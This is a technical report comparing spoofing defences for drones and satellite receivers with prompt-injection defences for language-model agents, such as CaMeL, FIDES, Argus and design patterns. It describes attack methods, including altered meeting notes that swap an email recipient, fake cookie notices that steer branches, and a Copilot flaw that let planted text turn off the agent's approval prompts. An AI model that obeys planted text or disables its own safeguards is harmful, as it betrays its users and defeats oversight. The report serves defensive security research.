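If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and the second model would accept about 42% of the false claims that the first one accepted.

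The team compared 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Yet the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

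The formula shows why using a checker from a different model family helps so little. If both error rates are 10%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers false agreement to 2.0%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce false agreement more than one from a different developer.

Adding more models has diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models carries only about two votes' worth of independent information. For estimates with equal variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the effective number of independent estimates is

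*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.44, nine estimates are worth about two, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

These measurements involved ordinary factual errors, with no attacker. Someone who plants text can search for wording that fools both the agent and its checker. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too, including models from different companies. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence under attack than Gorbett and colleagues' figures suggest.

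Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers.

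The test misses any error in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are then consistent, just as the distances between drones stay the same when the whole swarm shifts. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside both models, such as a bank's own record of a payment.

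## Authenticating sources and testing them with challenges

A bank's record of a payment is good evidence because only the bank can write it. A digital signature makes a message similarly hard to forge. The sender uses a private key to compute the signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now offers civilian users a form of this protection.

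### Galileo's authenticated messages

Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that a navigation message, which contains a satellite's orbit and clock data, came from Galileo unaltered. The service became operational on July 24, 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that supports OSNMA. The service's operators also plan to authenticate the data GPS satellites broadcast.

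The signal has little room for this. Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, in *OSNMA*, give the available space as 600 bits per satellite every 30 seconds, and a single ordinary signature would take up 512 of them. Galileo therefore authenticates each message with a short tag. In simplified form, it works like this:

- Galileo generates a chain of secret keys in advance, computing each key from the one that it will release next: *K*ₙ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ₙ). The function *H* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
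- A satellite broadcasts a message *m* with the tag MAC(*K*ₙ, *m*), a short code that depends on both the message and the key. At this point *K*ₙ is still secret.
- Later, the satellite broadcasts *K*ₙ. The receiver computes *H*(*K*ₙ) and checks that the result equals the previous key, which it already trusts.
- The receiver computes the tag again from *m* and *K*ₙ. If the result matches the tag that arrived earlier, the message is authentic.

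The receiver trusts the first key in the chain because Galileo has signed that one with an ordinary digital signature.

Once Galileo has released a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags, so the receiver has to be sure that the message and its tag arrived before the release. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require the receiver's clock to agree with Galileo's to within 30 seconds. If the error may be larger but stays below 330 seconds, the receiver can use only special tags whose keys Galileo releases five minutes later than usual. If the error could be 330 seconds or more, the receiver must not use OSNMA. The receiver can't take the time from the signals it is checking, so at startup it needs a good clock of its own or another source of time.

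Pirsiavash and colleagues, who work for a receiver manufacturer, tested a prototype before the service became operational. It authenticated messages 99.87% of the time under open sky in Calgary, but less than 79% of the time among the tall buildings downtown, where interruptions left the receiver with incomplete data. They also tested it at Jammertest, an event in Norway where the authorities deliberately broadcast interference. OSNMA flagged forged messages, but when the attack rebroadcast genuine signals, the messages passed OSNMA's authentication even though the receiver's position was false.

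That result is correct, since the messages did come from Galileo, but the position also depends on how long the signals took to arrive, which OSNMA doesn't authenticate. The 30-second rule doesn't help, because it protects only the keys. A delay of one microsecond is 30 million times shorter than the rule allows, and it can cause an error of 300 meters. A receiver that has been tracking the real signals, or has an accurate outside clock, may notice a delay of more than a few milliseconds. A valid tag also wouldn't reveal a mistake Galileo had made in the orbit data, so a receiver needs separate checks that the signals are fresh and that the data are true.

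Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service, addresses the timing. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports a test on September 16, 2026, in which five satellites broadcast an encrypted ranging signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. Validation will follow in 2027. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that users will download pieces of the signal's code, encrypted with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet released. A receiver can then record the signal, wait for the key and check whether the recording contains the right code, without storing any secret. A spoofer can't generate that code in advance but can still rebroadcast the whole signal, so the receiver also has to detect the added delay.

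Authentication also does not protect against jamming. A Finnish study found that strong jamming can degrade OSNMA, according to the RNT Foundation's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). A receiver that accepts only authenticated data will then have no position. That is safer than a false position only if the vehicle can operate without one.

### Testing whether a reading is live

Sensors that emit a signal and measure its reflection, such as LiDAR, can't rely on signatures to authenticate what they receive, because a wall can't sign an echo. PyCRA, a design from 2015, tests these sensors by switching the emitter off for brief, unpredictable moments. No echo should arrive then, so anything the sensor still receives is suspect.

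Suppose the sensor transmits nothing during a random 1% of its measurements, while an attacker transmits constantly and can't react. The chance that the attacker avoids detection for *n* measurements is 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% after 300. A real attacker can react, so the test works only if the sensor detects the attacker's signal before the attacker detects the silence. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed by analysis and on a real medical device that an attacker can bypass PyCRA completely. They concluded that no robust and general defense against the spoofing of active sensors existed at that time. Satellite receivers can't use this kind of challenge because they don't transmit.

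Physical watermarking tests the vehicle's response instead of the sensor's signal. The controller adds a small, secret, random variation to its commands, such as slight changes in throttle, and checks that the variation shows up in the readings. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes this as checking whether the system responds as its known dynamics predict. The method is mainly meant to detect replay attacks, in which someone records normal readings and plays them back to hide what is really happening. Replayed readings can pass an ordinary residual test because they were once genuine.

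In a simplified case where each variation affects only one reading, that reading is

*y* = *c* + *b*Δ*u* + *e*

Here *c* is the reading expected without a watermark, Δ*u* is the secret variation, *b* is the strength of its effect and *e* is sensor noise. The software knows Δ*u* and subtracts its effect, so a genuine reading leaves only the noise, with variance σ². A replayed reading contains the effect of an old variation. Subtracting the current one doesn't cancel it, and the residual's variance becomes

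σ² + 2*b*²*U*

where *U* is the variance of the watermark. If the watermark's effect is as large as the noise, a replay triples the variance. The chi-squared test that rejects 5% of genuine readings would then reject about 26% of replayed ones, and a test that adds up many readings would soon raise an alarm. With no watermark, *U* is zero and the replay looks normal.

A watermark keeps the vehicle from ever moving quite as smoothly as it could. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) treat balancing detection against control as an optimization problem, using a method that learns the system's properties as it runs. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020), a watermark quickly and repeatedly exposed replay attacks on a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale rover. A watermark is much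 less useful if the attacker merely adds an offset to live readings, because these still contain the vehicle's response to the watermark.

### What enforces the rule in an agent

A receiver uses code to check a tag, so the wording of the message doesn't affect the result. A random guess at a 40-bit tag succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. By comparison, about one in a thousand of Gray Swan's collected attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, and an attacker can raise that rate by writing better text.

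Of the 41 defenses in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 18 try to separate instructions from data in the agent's context. These defenses differ greatly in how much of that work they leave to the model. The table shows how the work is divided in the agent's closest counterparts to authentication and active tests.

| Defense | What code does | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed instructions | Verifies the sender | Ignoring unsigned instructions in the text it reads |
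| Content provenance | Verifies who made a document and whether it has changed | Deciding how far to rely on that source |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Treating marked text as data |
| Secret output tags | Discards output without the tag | Tagging only its answer to the user |
| Ranking sources by training | Labels each source | Following the higher-ranked source |
| Known-answer check | Compares the model's reply with a secret | Failing the test whenever planted text has taken over |

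Signatures suit a drone's radio link because every message is a command, and software can drop any message whose signature doesn't verify. Many drones lack even this protection, and Sharifi and colleagues cite researchers who showed that an attacker could inject control commands through a drone's weakly encrypted Wi-Fi link.

An email agent gains less from signed instructions. Its user has logged in, so the service can already identify the user's request. The injection risk arises when fetched emails enter the same context as that request. Code can't remove unsigned instructions from an email because it can't reliably identify which sentences are instructions, and the model can't reliably verify a signature by reading it. Signatures are more useful when instructions reach an agent through an open channel, for example from another company's agent.

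Digital signatures also have the same limits as Galileo's tags. If a supplier's mail server signs an invoice, the agent can tell where it came from. A dishonest supplier can still sign a false amount, and a genuine invoice will verify again if it is sent twice. Software can check freshness separately by keeping a list of paid invoices, which prevents double payment.

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who could have altered it. The C2PA standard, for example, lets cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to an image. Such a record would help an agent tell a manufacturer's manual from an altered copy. But most text on the web has no signed history, so an agent that rejected everything without one could read very little.

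#### Marks that the model has to respect

Spotlighting encloses outside text in delimiters or transforms it throughout, for instance by replacing every space with a special character. The prompt identifies text in this form as data. An attacker who can guess the delimiters may imitate them, so another method in Wang and colleagues' survey keeps changing them. This makes the delimiters harder to forge, much as a secret pulse pattern makes LiDAR echoes harder to forge. But LiDAR software automatically rejects an echo with the wrong pattern, whereas a language model can still follow an instruction in correctly marked text, as it usually did under adaptive attacks.

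FATH, also in the survey, moves part of the enforcement into code. The model has to put its answer to the user's request under a secret tag, and software discards the rest of the output. An attacker who doesn't know the tag can't forge it. But if planted text leads the model to treat the attacker's task as part of the user's request, the model will put the result under the valid tag. A related defense requires the model to quote the original instruction before acting on it, and has the same weakness.

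Developers can train a model to rank its sources in several ways. SecAlign trains a model to reject planted instructions, and another method trains it to recognize a fixed format that separates the request from the data. Software can label sources reliably because it tracks which text came from a tool, but the model has only a learned tendency to follow the ranking.

#### Hidden questions

A known-answer check, such as Data Sentinel's test with a secret word, is an agent's closest equivalent to a watermark. Ordinary code checks whether the model has repeated the word, and the attacker can't know the word in advance.

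A car's mass and engine determine how it responds to its throttle, so a recording made yesterday can't contain the effects of today's throttle variations. Nothing comparable prevents a hijacked model from repeating the secret word and later carrying out the planted instruction. Adaptive attacks got past Data Sentinel in every case. The check detects crude injections that make a model ignore everything else, but passing it is weak evidence that a document is safe.

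### Who may command and who may only inform

Burbano and colleagues' objection to authentication on public streets also applies in a disaster zone. Authentication requires a closed, well-defined set of trusted parties, such as the household members who may give orders to a smart speaker, and neither place has one. Burbano and colleagues also reject making the robot ignore all text, because people use signs to communicate things it needs to know. They mention videos of self-driving cars struggling with flaggers, the road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. An agent on the open web faces the same difficulty, since a useful page may come from an author it has never encountered.

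One reply is that an agent needs to authenticate only the parties that may give it orders, and these are usually few. A drone takes orders from its operator. Satellites and landmarks influence where it flies, but they can't give it a new mission. An email agent takes orders from its user and perhaps the user's employer. Everyone else can supply information, which the agent weighs as it pursues its user's goal.

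A flagger's sign is a hard case for this reply because the car is supposed to cooperate with the flagger, who isn't on anyone's list of trusted sources. If the sign says to stop, the reply works well, because the car can treat the sign as evidence of danger ahead and stop for its passengers' sake, whoever is holding it. An impostor could hold up the car this way, but so could anyone who stood in the road. Stopping isn't always safe, on a fast highway for example, but in most places a needless stop does little harm.

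Now suppose the sign says to proceed while an obstacle blocks the lane. The car should treat the sign as information, which is weak evidence against its own sensor readings, and stay where it is. This rule would have protected the small robotic car in CHAI's hallway test only if separate software had enforced it, because the model there identified the danger and went ahead anyway.

The reply is weaker when the car can't see what the flagger can. Suppose roadworks have closed one lane just before a bend, and a flagger's sign directs traffic into the oncoming lane. The sign permits a maneuver that the car would otherwise avoid, and it implies that someone is holding back the oncoming traffic, which the car can't check. If the car demands proof, it may wait indefinitely, and if it accepts the sign, anyone with a convincing copy can send it into oncoming traffic. Classifying the sign as information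 doesn't make the car safer, because a false report here leads to the same maneuver as a false order.

A road authority could help by publishing a digitally signed list of work sites and their hours. The car could then confirm that a flagger should be at that bend, but not that the person holding the sign is the flagger. After a crash or a landslide, the first people to direct traffic may be passersby, whom no such list would cover.

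Burbano and colleagues propose that the robot decide whether an instruction is *appropriate*, given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. This is compatible with the reply, since the robot would treat the sign as one consideration among several instead of as an order. The proposal doesn't specify what makes that judgment. If the same vision-language model reads the sign and judges it, the sign can influence both steps. A separate check of the LiDAR data avoids this problem, but LiDAR can't detect what is around the bend either.

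For most office work, an agent is in a better position than the car because it can usually wait and check with its user, who is authorized to give it orders. This defence therefore stops a planted order to forward mail, provided that something other than the model enforces it. It doesn't protect the tasks that Wang and colleagues call context-dependent. If a user tells an agent to restart a server whenever the log shows a fault, anyone who can write to the log can control when the server restarts without giving the agent an order.

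## Limiting what a deceived system can do

No detector, cross-check or signature stops every false observation, so engineers also limit the harm a vehicle or agent can do after accepting one.

### Speed limits and geofences

A speed limit reduces how far a misled vehicle can travel before someone notices. At 5 m/s, a drone covers 50 meters in ten seconds, and at 15 m/s it covers 150. Lower speed also shortens the distance a drone needs to stop, which PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives as

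*v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking deceleration. A drone that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 24 meters to stop from 12 m/s, but only 6 meters from half that speed. Against a GPS spoofer, a cap on motor power is safer than a limit that relies on measured speed, because a forged signal can misstate speed as well as position.

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone should not cross. The PX4 autopilot responds only after the drone has crossed it. If the drone must never cross the boundary, PX4's developers recommend setting a second fence inside the first, at least the drone's stopping distance from it.

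The software checks the drone's reported position against the fence, so spoofing can defeat the fence. If the fence has a radius of 200 meters and an attacker shifts the reported position by 50 meters, the drone can fly up to 250 meters from the center without triggering the response. An attacker can also make a drone well inside the fence appear to be outside it.

### A simple controller that can take over

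Learned or highly tuned controllers often perform well, but nobody can prove them safe in every situation. The Simplex architecture pairs such a controller with a simpler, verified one. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits the design to Sha (2001) and cites its use in flight control and spacecraft.

A third component, the decision module, monitors the vehicle's state and the complex controller's commands. It hands control to the simple controller when the vehicle approaches the limit of safe operation. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the vehicle safe or bring it back to safety, for example by stopping it.

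The decision module has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a vehicle is 30 meters from a wall and approaching at 12 m/s, and the simple controller needs 24 meters to stop. The vehicle will be exactly 24 meters away in half a second, so the simple controller must take over by then. Some systems find that moment by continually calculating which states the vehicle could reach next.

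Simplex limits the harm from bad decisions, but in its usual form both controllers receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes. If a forged reading puts the wall 60 meters away, the decision module waits too long and the simple controller brakes too late. *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a review, concludes that Simplex does not address sensor spoofing. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that engineers who rely on a Simplex fallback must analyze every sensor, processor and power supply that the two controllers share.

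A safety filter can account for spoofing by not relying on a single estimate of the system's state. The *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) considers every state that is plausible if some sensors may be false, widens each one to allow for noise, and permits only commands that are safe in all of them. If the readings mean a drone could be 5 or 50 meters from a wall, the filter treats it as 5 meters away. The paper gives a formal safety guarantee and tests the method on a drone in simulation and in experiments. This approach makes the filter cautious, and if two plausible states called for opposite maneuvers, no command would be safe in both.

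Most of these filters prevent collisions and similar physical dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they don't check whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission. For example, a collision filter would let a spoofed drone fly to the wrong town as long as its path was clear.

### Fallback states, and attackers who want them

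When something goes wrong, PX4 by default usually makes the drone hover briefly so that the pilot can intervene, then carries out a preset action. The options include, in increasing severity, hovering, returning home, landing, and stopping the motors, which makes a drone in flight fall.

These actions depend on information that an attack may have corrupted. Returning home requires a valid global position, and a controlled landing requires at least a local position estimate. With neither, PX4 can only descend. It starts this sequence if position data stop arriving or the estimated error becomes too large, but a skilled spoofer can avoid triggering it by supplying steady data that look precise. Owners of drones with two receivers can also set PX4 to respond when the receivers' horizontal positions differ by more than a set distance, five meters by default. This check does not detect spoofing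 from a single antenna that gives every receiver in range the same false position.

An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. In 2019, the nonprofit C4ADS examined nearly 10,000 suspected cases of GPS spoofing linked to Russia. iHLS's *Russia's Extreme Counter-Drone Move* reports that the false coordinates were all those of airports. Many commercial drones are programmed to land or shut down in an airport's airspace, and Foreign Policy's *Russia Is Tricking GPS to Protect Putin* describes the spoofing as a way for the president's bodyguards to make them do so. The article says only that this should work "in theory", so the choice of airports is better evidence of what the spoofing was for than of whether it worked.

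Changing the fallback doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker can try to trigger any predictable response. Designers can only choose a fallback whose consequences they can accept where the drone is flying. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model that accepts images to plan the recovery with common sense once the drone has detected an attack. However, CHAI, of which Burbano is the first author, showed that a printed sign can mislead such a model about where to land.

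### Design patterns for language agents

*GURU* applies Simplex directly to language agents. The agents propose outputs, a validated solver or similar program serves as the verified fallback, and a rules engine chooses between the two. This suits engineering calculations, for which verified programs exist. No verified program can answer a customer's email, so the fallback for most office agents is to refuse or to ask.

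*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumption as Simplex, that the complex component may fail. Under its principle, once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
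|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it receives outside content | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
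| Dual LLM | A model without tools processes outside text, and the model with tools handles the results only by name | Supply a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside content arrives | Supply a false value or alter text |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Affect the action chosen before the deletion |

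Context minimization is for cases where the user's own message contains the attack, perhaps because the user pasted in a stranger's text. The other patterns mostly rely on that message being safe, so they would do little about the weakness involving pasted text that Anthropic's testers found in Claude Opus 5.5.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. Each pattern makes an agent more secure by limiting the tasks it can do. An action selector can send a customer a link to their last order, but it can't look at the order and decide what to do about it.

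### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. It builds on the dual LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It works in five steps:

- A planning model receives the user's request and no outside content. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that lists the tool calls, their order and any conditions.
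- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
- If a step requires information from outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer has to fit a set format, such as an email address, and goes into a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
- The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
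- Before each tool call, a short piece of code checks the tool, its inputs and their labels against a policy, and either allows or blocks the call.

The labels come from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security. *SPA* (2026) applies the approach to agents that persist from one request to the next. It distinguishes integrity labels, which record how far a value can be trusted, from confidentiality labels, which record who may receive it.

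Microsoft's FIDES uses both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. If a summary draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the summary:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* + *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose a summary draws on two documents. Ana, Bob and Carla may read the first, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read the second. The summary can then go only to Bob and Carla. Anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the summary, so one untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted.

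FIDES then allows an action with consequences only if untrusted text had no part in choosing it, and releases information only to people allowed to read it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets its planning model choose one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, so the model can pass them on without processing their contents.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. FIDES can send a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model and let the policy accept the answer, on the reasoning that one bit can't carry an instruction. But the answer can still be false. If the question is whether the department head approved a refund, a false "yes" is enough for the fraud to succeed.

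### Sending a report to an address in the notes

Willison works through a similar example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to Bob, whose address is in the notes from their last meeting. An attacker has edited the notes.

The planning model writes a program that opens the notes, extracts Bob's address, fetches the report and sends it. If an attacker has planted an instruction to forward the user's mailbox as well, the system does not forward it, because the program is fixed and has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools.

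Suppose the attacker has replaced Bob's address with another one. The quarantined model extracts the new address correctly, and it has the right format. The program sends one report to one address, as planned, but the attacker receives it. DeepMind's researchers identified this flaw in the dual LLM pattern and designed CaMeL's labels and policies to fix it.

The address came from the notes, so it carries an untrusted label. A policy can let the sending tool run without the user's approval only if the recipient is on a list of known contacts. The user would then be asked about the attacker's address, but also about Bob's if he is a genuine new client. If the attacker substitutes the address of another known contact, the report goes to the wrong person without the user being asked, unless the report's confidentiality label excludes that person.

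Confidentiality labels also help if the attacker changes the name of the requested document. The agent might then fetch a salary list instead of the report, but a rule on who may read each document would block the email unless Bob was allowed to see salaries, in which case he would get the wrong document.

A newer system can detect the problem before it opens the notes. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues translate CaMeL's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and check every path against written rules. One rule for payments is

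Always(send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source)

A similar rule for messages would reject the plan to email Bob, since the program shows that the recipient's address will come from untrusted text. The checker returns the offending path, and the planning model tries to repair the program, perhaps by looking Bob up in the company directory. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also can't evaluate values that are known only when the program runs, so it leaves those to CaMeL's own checks.

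### Security and lost tasks

On the AgentDojo benchmark, He and colleagues tested CaMeL and IPIGuard. Like CaMeL, IPIGuard plans its tool calls in advance, but it lets the agent make extra calls that only read data. The table shows each system's results averaged over four fixed kinds of attack.

| Model and defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
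|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, IPIGuard | 74% | 67% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 60% | 48% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 37% | 39% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, IPIGuard | 58% | 53% | 2% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, agents using it completed about a third fewer tasks than undefended agents and used roughly five times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but these figures don't support that. The gap may narrow with better planning models, since the planner has to anticipate everything without seeing any data.

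A zero in this table is stronger evidence for CaMeL than it would be for a filter, because no wording can add a step to CaMeL's program once it is written, whereas someone may still find wording that gets past a filter. The zero doesn't cover false data, because He and colleagues left out attacks in which the user had fully delegated a choice to the altered content.

IPIGuard completed more tasks than the undefended Gemini agent, partly because Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time. IPIGuard avoided this by planning in advance. Its freedom to make extra tool calls that read data also helped, though He and colleagues link that freedom to the attacks that succeeded.

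Costa and colleagues report that FIDES also stopped every injection in AgentDojo when its policies were on. Hiding text in variables was not enough on its own, since practical attacks got through with the policies off. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Isolation can reduce task performance less if the main agent may still adapt its plan. The system from Wen and colleagues combines separate workers, which read outside text, with added checks. On AgentDojo, attacks against it succeeded 0.78% of the time, and it completed 64.4% of its tasks when not under attack, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. Isolation without the checks let 2.19% of attacks through. An attacker still has some influence because the main agent chooses its next step after receiving the workers' values.

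### Agents that operate a screen

A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard, because the planner can't predict what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write branches for situations that may arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A separate vision model describes the screen, a second check returns true or false, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

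These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

The attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can influence which one the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. Because the plan includes dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Like the autopilot at White Sands, the agent has followed its instructions correctly after accepting a false report.

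Policies are of little use here because the same click command may close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model, and built attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system that also restricts what the agent may do within each branch. For example, permissions expire when the agent moves to another branch. The complete system blocked every attack in the tests, but 174 of 199 attacks succeeded when the team disabled the protection that each group of attacks targeted. This is strong evidence that trusted planning alone is insufficient. It is weaker evidence of how well COBRA would stop new attacks, because the groups of test attacks match COBRA's own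 protections.

### Enforcement by the operating system

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent around its interpreter. Argus, the system presented in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), leaves the agent unchanged and puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus records the user's request and compares these operations with it.

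The wording of planted text matters less when the kernel enforces the limits. An attacker may disguise an order to get it past a filter, but the agent still has to open the same file to carry it out. The kernel's limits also still apply if the agent turns off its own safeguards. A vulnerability found in GitHub Copilot in 2025, for example, allowed planted text to make the agent change a settings file so that it no longer asked the user before running commands.

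When Argus finds a violation, it stops only the offending process, gives the agent the reason and lets it try another approach. It ends the session after a limited number of violations. Kashyap and colleagues tested it with four models in 126 attacked and 43 harmless runs. Its success rate against attacks ranged from 61.1% to 100%, depending on the model, and they report an average blocking rate of 74.1%. The agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on harmless tasks.

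Argus lets agents complete far more tasks than CaMeL did in He and colleagues' tests but stops fewer attacks, although the two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison. Argus may miss some attacks because simple rules can't settle every case, so it also has to interpret whether an operation fits the user's request. A kernel check also works at a low level. If it can detect only a connection to the company's usual mail service, it can't distinguish an email to Bob from one to the attacker.

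Sandboxes, which restrict a program's access to files and networks, have the same gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected agent can still send out data in a plausible message. It proposes combining the sandbox with CaMeL's checks on individual calls.

### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison has a simpler rule for preventing data theft. Data is at risk when an agent has access to private information, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, he argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that outside communication is generally the easiest to remove.

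An article in The Economist suggested that AI engineers should build in redundancy, as Victorian bridge builders did when they couldn't trust their iron. Willison objected in response that in security, "99% is a failing grade". Unlike a flaw in iron, an attacker looks for the weakest point and can keep trying.

The rule is easy to apply to an agent that summarizes private files and never needs to send anything. Developers also have to close less obvious channels, such as links in the agent's answer that carry data to an outside server. The rule covers only data theft, so an agent without outside communication can still delete files or give its user a false summary.

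The request to email Bob needs all three ingredients, so removing one would make the task impossible. A company can instead narrow an ingredient, such as by letting the agent send mail only to the company's own staff. This limits the agent's actions much as a geofence limits a drone's, except that code can check an email's recipient exactly, while a drone has to measure its position.

### Asking the user

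Human confirmation covers the questions that rules can't decide, such as whether a new address is Bob's. It works only if the person knows the answer and pays attention. CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among its limitations, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

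The user may also have asked the agent to find the address because they didn't know it. If the confirmation prompt contains only a question about whether to send the report, they have nothing to check. A better prompt would include the full address, the fact that it came from the meeting notes, and a list of who could have edited them. Ordinary code can supply these details from CaMeL's labels, so the user doesn't have to rely on an explanation from a model that planted text may have influenced.

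Confirmation prompts are also easier to take seriously when there are fewer of them. If the system allows known recipients and asks only about new ones, the person's attention goes to the cases the software doesn't have enough evidence to decide.

### What counts as a safe state

If nobody answers its request for confirmation, an agent can leave an email unsent, but a drone that hovers while it waits for its pilot drains its battery. A false alarm usually only delays an agent's work, so its decision module can be much stricter than an aircraft's.

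Pausing can do harm. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If an intruder is using that computer, the wait gives them more time. An attacker therefore has a reason to trigger the pause deliberately, as with the airport rule on drones.

The agent also loses its advantage once it sends an email. A drone that has drifted off course can often fly back when its position readings are correct again, but nobody can recall a report sent to an attacker. The check therefore has to come before the agent sends the email. The agent can open the notes, prepare the message and save it as a draft before the check, because the user can undo all of those steps.
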